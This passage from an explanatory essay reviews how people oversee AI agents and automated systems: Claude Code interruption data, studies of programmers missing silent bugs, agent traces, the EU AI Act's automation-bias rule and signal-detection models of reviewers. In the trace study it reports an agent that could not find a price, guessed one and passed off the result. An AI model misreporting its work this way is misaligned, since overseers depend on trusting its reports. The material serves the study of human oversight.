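Anthropic published its results when it made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers, so it had a commercial interest in the results. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems.

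### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that experienced users of Claude Code lean towards this approach. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

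Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, which is plausible because someone who approves every step in advance has less need to interrupt. However, people don't necessarily interrupt because they have caught an error. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or a correction, while in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures also compare people at different levels of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

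Interviews give less reason to think that developers watch agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and reviewing the result, but they rarely watched the agent at work and mostly skimmed when they did. They gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they may have had little reason to watch.

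Interrupting an agent also works only if the user notices the problem before the damage is permanent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A late interruption may still help with the rest. But the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

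### Faulty code that passes its tests

Once the agent has finished, the developer has to decide whether the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible error that made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent error that the tests missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

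Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the code they had failed to fix as in the code they had fixed, so an organisation could not use such ratings to decide which code needs a second look. The time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether the error had been fixed. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of that difference must be the time the repair took.

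Most participants did try to check the code, but many of their checks could not have revealed the error.

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors without going through all these steps.

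In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from what each member owed, but it ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. Participants fixed the error in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes when one began just as the other ended, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

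Participants improved after seeing their results halfway through. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more likely to recognise the error. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the feedback.

### Attention after a visible error

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible error made people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the task came directly after one with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that the effect fades after a single success.

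The samples are small, and the 1 in 11 comes from only six people. The idea that a visible error makes people briefly more alert also doesn't quite fit the other results. Participants who had not yet seen a visible error in that round fixed about 39% of silent errors, so the success rate should have returned to about 39% once the alertness wore off, but it fell to 9%. Some of the drop is probably chance, though a correct result straight after a failure might also make people too trusting.

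In the spacecraft experiment, by contrast, students who saw an early failure checked more carefully for the rest of the session. They had a fixed list of readings to check, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong. It may be easier to stay diligent with a list than to keep thinking of new tests.

In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, developers often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to read the code. That may be true, but reviewers would then have to check the tests instead. A developer who asks the agent to write the tests still has to notice when they miss a case, such as a refund.

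### Records of the agent's steps

Agents usually leave a record of what they did, called a trace, which can run to many pages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find mistakes. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web instead of writing code, but its traces posed a similar problem.

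In the first study, participants found the traces long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps (39%) and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (65%). Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

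Only the third study directly compared a new interface with the standard trace. The new interface listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant part of the trace. The counts below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
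| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of only two answers, and the catch rate did not change. The time saved could also be due to chance in such a small study. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is more worrying, because someone who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague or look again. One possible cause is that the interface put a green tick beside every requirement marked as met in the trace, even when the trace was wrong.

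Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar shortcut. They judged the agent's work by its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan can stop an agent from taking the wrong approach but cannot reveal a mistake it makes while carrying out a good plan. A developer who has just spent time improving a plan may also feel that most of the checking is done.

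### Checking code that someone else wrote

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's code was harder to check than their own because they had not thought it through and because there was so much of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

The developers tended to trust the agent most when they knew least. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked fine. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and the overlap between the testers and the automated check shows that they may not.

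Skill at the task seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent errors, compared with 39% for self-rated intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies now design agents weakens the skills overseers need, as an AI tool may have done among the Polish endoscopists.

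Developers adjust their effort to the stakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, and others who let agents run freely on prototypes they would soon throw away. One participant in Dissanayake's experiment said they would have checked more carefully if the tasks had been important, so developers may catch more silent errors at work than people did in the experiment. But a third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent error. If such errors are much rarer at work, developers will have less reason to spend another five minutes looking for one.

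## The European rule that overseers must stay aware of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that to their knowledge no earlier EU law named a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in the drafting history to explain why the Act names only this one.

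### What providers and deployers must do

A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law regulates, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also generally high-risk if it is intended for use in one of eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Mammography software and bail risk scores would usually be high-risk. Software development is not on the list, so a coding agent is not high-risk just because a company relies on it.

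Article 14 places its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to put in place, or do both. An overseer must be able to:

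- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop with a button or something similar.

The article sets no minimum catch rate. An overseer could have every ability on the list and still miss most of the system's errors.

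The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of wrong matches, but at least one will reject 19% of correct ones. If both misjudge the same blurred faces, the second checker adds little. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

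The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They can otherwise organise the work as they like, and Article 26 does not limit how many outputs one person may have to review in a day.

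### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither article binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the eight listed areas would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates for new systems.

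| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system in a listed area, such as hiring or policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Any other system already on the market | Only after a significant change to its design |

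The exemption for existing systems covers future copies of a design as well as those already sold. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without complying with Article 14.

The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary training has the same wording as before in the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

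### Draft standards on testing

Article 14 is so general that companies will look to technical standards to learn what to do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards bodies are developing several to guide compliance testing. The European draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias".

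A duty to test would go beyond the wording of Article 14, because a test has to measure what overseers do as well as what they know. But the two clauses together take up less than a page of the roughly 30-page draft. The draft devotes more space to people who check biometric matches, with separate clauses on their independence and competence. None of its headings refers to overseers who reject a system's output too often.

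Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, and the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles. The standards may matter more than the guidelines, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard can generally presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

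### Proving that an overseer was unaware

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not meet its duty just by mentioning automation bias in the manual. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view someone has to check whether the measures work. If overseers show automation bias, that could be evidence that the provider failed, and the provider could face a substantial fine. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a mention in the manual as enough, because awareness is a state of mind.

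The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer controls many other causes of automation bias, such as how many cases each person gets and how tired they are by the end of a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained people should include making them aware of this bias, although Article 26 never mentions it.

Proving that automation bias caused a particular mistake would be hard. In the British mammography study, readers missed about twice as many cancers with the tool as without it, so nearly half of the misses with the tool would have happened anyway. Nothing about a single missed cancer shows whether the tool caused the miss.

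A regulator would need to examine many decisions or carry out an expensive reconstruction of the work. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion of the working conditions, including what the deployer told overseers about automation bias and how quickly the overseers made decisions. Such records can mislead. In the spacecraft experiment, some students opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so their screen logs would have suggested that they had checked it properly.

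Sometimes nobody can be certain that a system's output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That falls short of the provider's promise, but the overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies less on statistics, and might reasonably judge the selection fair. Without an agreed right answer, a regulator cannot show that the overseer relied too much on the system.

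Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They suggest that the best approach may be to test each oversight arrangement with real people, but they expect lawmakers to object to the cost and offer a checklist as an alternative. A checklist can show whether a provider displayed a warning, but not whether the warning helped anyone catch more errors.

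### Whether warnings change what people do

Warnings and training do not stop people from accepting errors. The students in the spacecraft experiment were told to check every diagnosis, the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating a language model's output, and the programmers looking for silent errors knew that the tests covered only basic functions. People in all three groups still missed errors. Students who had also seen the aid fail accepted fewer wrong diagnoses than those who were only told to check.

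None of these experiments compared people who were warned with people who were not, so the warnings may have prevented some mistakes. The warnings also differed. A programmer who is told what the tests leave out knows what to check, which they would not learn from being told that people tend to trust machines too much.

A general warning would probably have the same effect as Boris's manager telling him to be more suspicious, unless it makes people look harder. The DeepMind fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict caught about 45% of its errors and rejected 14% of its correct verdicts. If a warning raised their catch rate to the 61.5% of the unaided fact-checkers without improving their ability to tell right from wrong, they would reject about 25% of correct verdicts. With 50 errors among 1,000 verdicts, they would catch 8 more errors and reject about 108 more correct verdicts.

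### The objection that oversight rules give false comfort

Some critics object to relying on human overseers at all. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that many policies treat a human overseer as what makes a government's use of an algorithm acceptable. If people cannot do the job, such a policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves its faults in place. It also lets agencies and suppliers blame the person who signed off. For example, if a company disciplined one of the testers in Anthropic's permission study for approving the dangerous command, it would be punishing a mistake that most of the testers made.

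The AI Act partly addresses this objection. It requires oversight in addition to other measures, such as accuracy and risk management. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 bind companies and public bodies, not individual overseers. Cuatrecasas reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk when a human is involved.

However, the Act has an exception that fits Green's description. A provider can decide that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions. One condition concerns systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them. Radiologists in Milan showed such over-reliance when they gave up correct readings for the AI's wrong ratings. Under this exception, the promise of human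 review would exempt a system from the article that warns about automation bias.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

### Overrides as a protection for the person affected

The power to override a machine may be worth keeping even if the people who hold it make slightly worse predictions than the machine. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain a fact that the system has no field for to a person who can act on it. An override also allows for mercy, as when the Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants. And it lets people step in when a system fails completely, which may happen too rarely to affect average accuracy.

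This is a good reason to keep the power, but it doesn't show that Article 14 protects the person affected, because the overseer can use the power against that person as well as for them. In the bail study, judges overruled the algorithm slightly more often to detain people than to release them. The double check on biometric matches is a better safeguard in this respect, because nobody can act on a match unless both checkers confirm it.

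A power that overseers rarely use may also have little legal effect. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive for the loan, even if a bank employee formally made the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the AI Act.

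### Why the article names only over-acceptance

Article 14 covers the risk that overseers accept too much, but not the risk that they reject too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy. Lawmakers may tolerate human error as long as it does not hand decisions over to machines. There is also a practical case for the imbalance. Deployers already have a reason to discourage needless rejections because they bought the system to save time or money, whereas the harm from a wrong acceptance often falls on somebody else.

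But overseers also harm people when they needlessly reject a system's output, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the article could encourage this. A provider worried about fines might design a system to make overseers doubt its output, so that they overrule it more often than they should.

Whether the imbalance is defensible depends on how the output affects the person concerned. If a system flags someone for arrest or a fraud investigation, rejecting the flag usually spares them that arrest or investigation, so a rule that leans towards rejection makes sense. But rejecting a system's finding of a possible tumour can be fatal. Radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial already seemed to require stronger evidence before recalling women whom only the AI had flagged, and a warning about automation bias might lead them to require even more.

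Under the article, overseers must understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations, and interpret its output correctly. Someone who routinely dismisses correct findings does neither, so a standard could require tests for over-rejection as well as over-reliance without any change to the law.

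## What the cases share and what they predict about reviewers

The AI Act mentions only over-acceptance, but people in these studies also made the opposite mistake, over-rejection. The 2015 forecasting experiments suggest that people over-reject an algorithm when they have seen it make errors and must choose between relying on it entirely and not using it at all. Over-acceptance, the mammography and coding experiments suggest, happens when errors are rare, give no obvious sign and take a lot of effort to check for. Six of the cases differ enough to roughly test this hypothesis.

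| Case | Errors | How common | What the person judged | Feedback | Extra knowledge | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who had watched a model | Visible | Most forecasts were off | Whole method | Immediate | No | Over-rejection |
| Bail judges | Visible after a release, silent after a detention | Fairly common | Single outputs | Late and one-sided | Yes | Over-rejection |
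| Child-welfare screeners given faulty scores | Silent, but easy to check | A minority of scores | Single outputs | Little | Yes | Mixed |
| Mammogram readers | Silent | Common in tests, rare in clinics | Single outputs | Late or none | Little | Over-acceptance |
| Programmers whose tests missed an error | Silent | A third of tasks | Single outputs | Halfway through | Little | Over-acceptance |
| Testers approving an agent's commands | Unflagged, but readable | One per session | Single outputs | None | Little | Over-acceptance |

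Over-acceptance seems to occur with silent errors, but the errors need not be rare, since they were common in the programming and mammography experiments. The effort of checking explains these two cases better, but it explains the testers less well, because each had to read only one clearly dangerous command.

The child-welfare screeners also faced silent errors, yet they often made up for scores that were too low. They had the original records at hand, so checking took little effort. They did worse with mistaken mandatory flags, perhaps partly because overruling one took more effort.

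The other half of the hypothesis fits the forecasters but few other people. Bail judges ruled on one defendant at a time, and about 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm. Radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's chest X-ray predictions, although few of them called it inaccurate. Judges, radiologists and forecasters could all fall back on their own judgment, and confidence in it may explain over-rejection at least as well as the algorithm's visible mistakes do. Visible mistakes can even be useful. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell no further than the tool's failures justified, and the students who saw the spacecraft aid fail checked it more carefully afterwards.

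These cases also differ in stakes, skill and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, as an experiment can. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were between 70% and 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and were worse at detecting failures when they were busier.

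The gap may disappear when neither kind of error is as noticeable as a false alarm. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

### How a careful reviewer can miss most errors

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones arouse more than some wrong ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects every output that arouses suspicion above some threshold.

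*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives the usual formula for where the threshold lies:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

When c is 0, the threshold is midway between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting anything.

The best threshold is the level of suspicion at which accepting and rejecting would do equal harm on average. If correct and wrong outputs were equally common, an output exactly at the threshold would be e^(d′ × c) times as likely to be wrong as correct. When correct outputs are more common, or needless rejections do more harm, that factor has to be larger to justify a rejection. Solving for c gives:

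best c = ln[(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a needless rejection ÷ harm of a miss)] ÷ d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is higher than most reviewers in these studies achieved, the formula gives the following results.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Harm of a miss, relative to a needless rejection | Best c | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors missed per 10,000 outputs | Correct outputs rejected per 10,000 |
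|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 90 | 5 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When only 1% of outputs are wrong, even a fairly odd-looking one is probably correct, so a reviewer who wants to make the fewest mistakes should approve nearly everything. That reviewer makes 95 mistakes in 10,000 outputs. Approving everything unread would produce 100, so if the two kinds of mistake did equal harm, the review would hardly be worth doing.

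If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the best catch rate goes back up to 84%, but the reviewer then rejects about 19 correct outputs for every error caught. An employer who wants that catch rate has to accept those rejections. Many reviewers instead have more reason to avoid needless rejections than misses, because a colleague complains about each needless rejection, while nobody may ever trace a miss back to them. A low catch rate can be a sensible response to these incentives, even from an attentive reviewer.

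Real reviewers are often less sensitive than this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of planted errors while rejecting 10% of correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as harmful as rejecting a correct output, a reviewer with this sensitivity would minimize total harm by rejecting so rarely that they caught only about one error in 4,000. To catch 84%, they would have to reject about 45% of correct outputs. The experts also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

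The formula treats sensitivity as fixed, but a reviewer can usually raise it by looking longer, and there is less reason to do so when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where looking up one figure takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). At an error rate of 1%, the full check would prevent an average loss of only 6 minutes per draft. The paper's experiment tested an AI reviewer, not people. The AI checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though not in the pattern the calculation predicts.

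### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity directly by having people search pictures for objects such as weapons or tools. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among other objects. Half of the people could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

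| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | d′, calculated from these averages | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 10% |

Among people who could not correct their answers, misses tripled while sensitivity stayed the same, as the theory predicts when only the threshold moves. But the results from people who could correct themselves show that this was not entirely a sensible adjustment. When tools were rarest, they missed 27% at first and cut that to 10% by correcting themselves with the key, without raising more false alarms. They had often seen the tool a moment after answering that there was none. Answering too quickly had made them less accurate in a way that changing the threshold alone could not have fixed.

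Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would carry over to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan instead of under 3 seconds on a picture. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that it probably does. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of mammograms then showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

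The radiologists' threshold moved much less than the formula would require if their view of the harms had stayed the same. Their threshold in the laboratory would be optimal if a missed cancer were about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the formula predicts that they would catch only about 1% of the cancers in the clinic. They caught 70%, which would be optimal if a miss were about 80 times as bad. They may well have cared more about real patients. Their d′ was also somewhat lower in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8), so the change in threshold may not explain all the extra misses.

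Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

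Feedback after every picture made the shift larger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. In some tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting doubtful items as targets when real ones become scarce. Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right may therefore see their catch rate fall less than many laboratory studies suggest. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large effect.

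The rarity of a particular kind of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI-written code could likewise be good at catching common errors but miss a kind that occurs once a year.

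Incentives explain part of the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still affected them more than reward did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If attention drifts when there is little to find, better incentives may not be enough to restore it.

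### Whether people and AI do better together

Catching errors helps only if the reviewer doesn't also spoil too much correct work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The results are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

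| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

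Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and every rejected output gives way to a correct one if it was wrong and a wrong one if it was correct, a reviewer improves on the AI only when:

catch rate ÷ false rejection rate > share correct ÷ share wrong

The experts who checked the video ratings were 4.4 times as likely to reject a wrong rating as a correct one. At that ratio, their review would improve an AI that is wrong more than about 19% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. For the unaided fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, the threshold is about 32%. The AI was wrong more often than that on the uncertain sentences sent to people, but much less often overall, so reviewing every sentence the same way would have lowered accuracy.

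The average of −0.23 warrants some caution. Picking the better performer after seeing the results counts any good luck in its favor, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most experiments give people little chance to learn how to work with the AI.

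The loss has nevertheless reappeared with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI. In its October 2026 version, people did better with AI than alone (0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers). But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

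In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested what happens when a single system improves, which comparisons between different experiments cannot show. The study gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs to assess and randomly varied the quality of the AI's recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to better advice giving people less reason to make an effort.

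### Predictions for people who review AI

Any of these predictions could be wrong. The grades reflect the evidence about people checking automated systems, so a finding well established only in other tasks is graded moderate.

1. As errors become rarer, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them and also reject fewer correct outputs. Support is moderate. The search experiments agree closely, and the radiologists' results fit them. A direct test would give the same reviewers the same errors, first among 20% of outputs and later among 2%.

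2. Reviewers who lose more from a miss will catch more errors, but they will also reject more correct outputs unless they gain time or information. Support is weak. Rewards helped people find rare targets, but the DeepMind fact-checkers still followed wrong verdicts when good work could double their pay.

3. When errors are rare, telling reviewers after every item whether they were right will make them more accepting. Support is moderate and comes almost entirely from search tasks. Feedback on a whole batch may work differently, since programmers caught more silent errors after seeing their results halfway through.

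4. Reviewers will accept more silent errors than visible ones, especially when checking takes a lot of work. Support is strong. Monitoring experiments, mammography and programming all point this way, and the child-welfare screeners show that cheap checking can offset the problem.

5. After a visible error, people who can abandon the system will use it less, while people who have to keep using it will check it more closely. Support is strong for the first part and mixed for the second. The spacecraft students stayed careful, but the programmers soon seemed to relax, and early errors made no difference to the people checking greenhouse gas figures.

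6. Reviewers will improve on a system when they have relevant information that it lacks, and will over-reject when they have only information that seems relevant. Support is moderate. The Colorado social workers knew about the new allegation, and clinical history made radiologists more accurate. Most bail judges also had extra information but used it badly. Giving some reviewers a useful extra fact and others a useless one, at random, would settle the matter.

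7. Once a system is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, letting them overrule it freely will lower overall accuracy. Support is strong as a statement about averages, because both meta-analyses found such losses. *Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that people do depend more on diagnostic aids as these become more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. The prediction would fail for reviewers who choose their overrides well, as the best bail judges did.

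8. As systems improve, the errors that remain will be harder for reviewers to recognise, so sensitivity will fall along with the catch rate. Support is weak. Developers tend to fix the obvious failures first, and in Anthropic's study the testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the automated check missed than on those it stopped. Nobody seems to have given the same reviewers the errors of successive versions of one system, which would show whether their sensitivity falls.

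## Designing review for both failures

To catch more errors without rejecting more correct work, an intervention has to improve reviewers' sensitivity (d′), not just shift the threshold at which they object. Many studies report only how often people followed wrong advice, which is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Making people think before they accept

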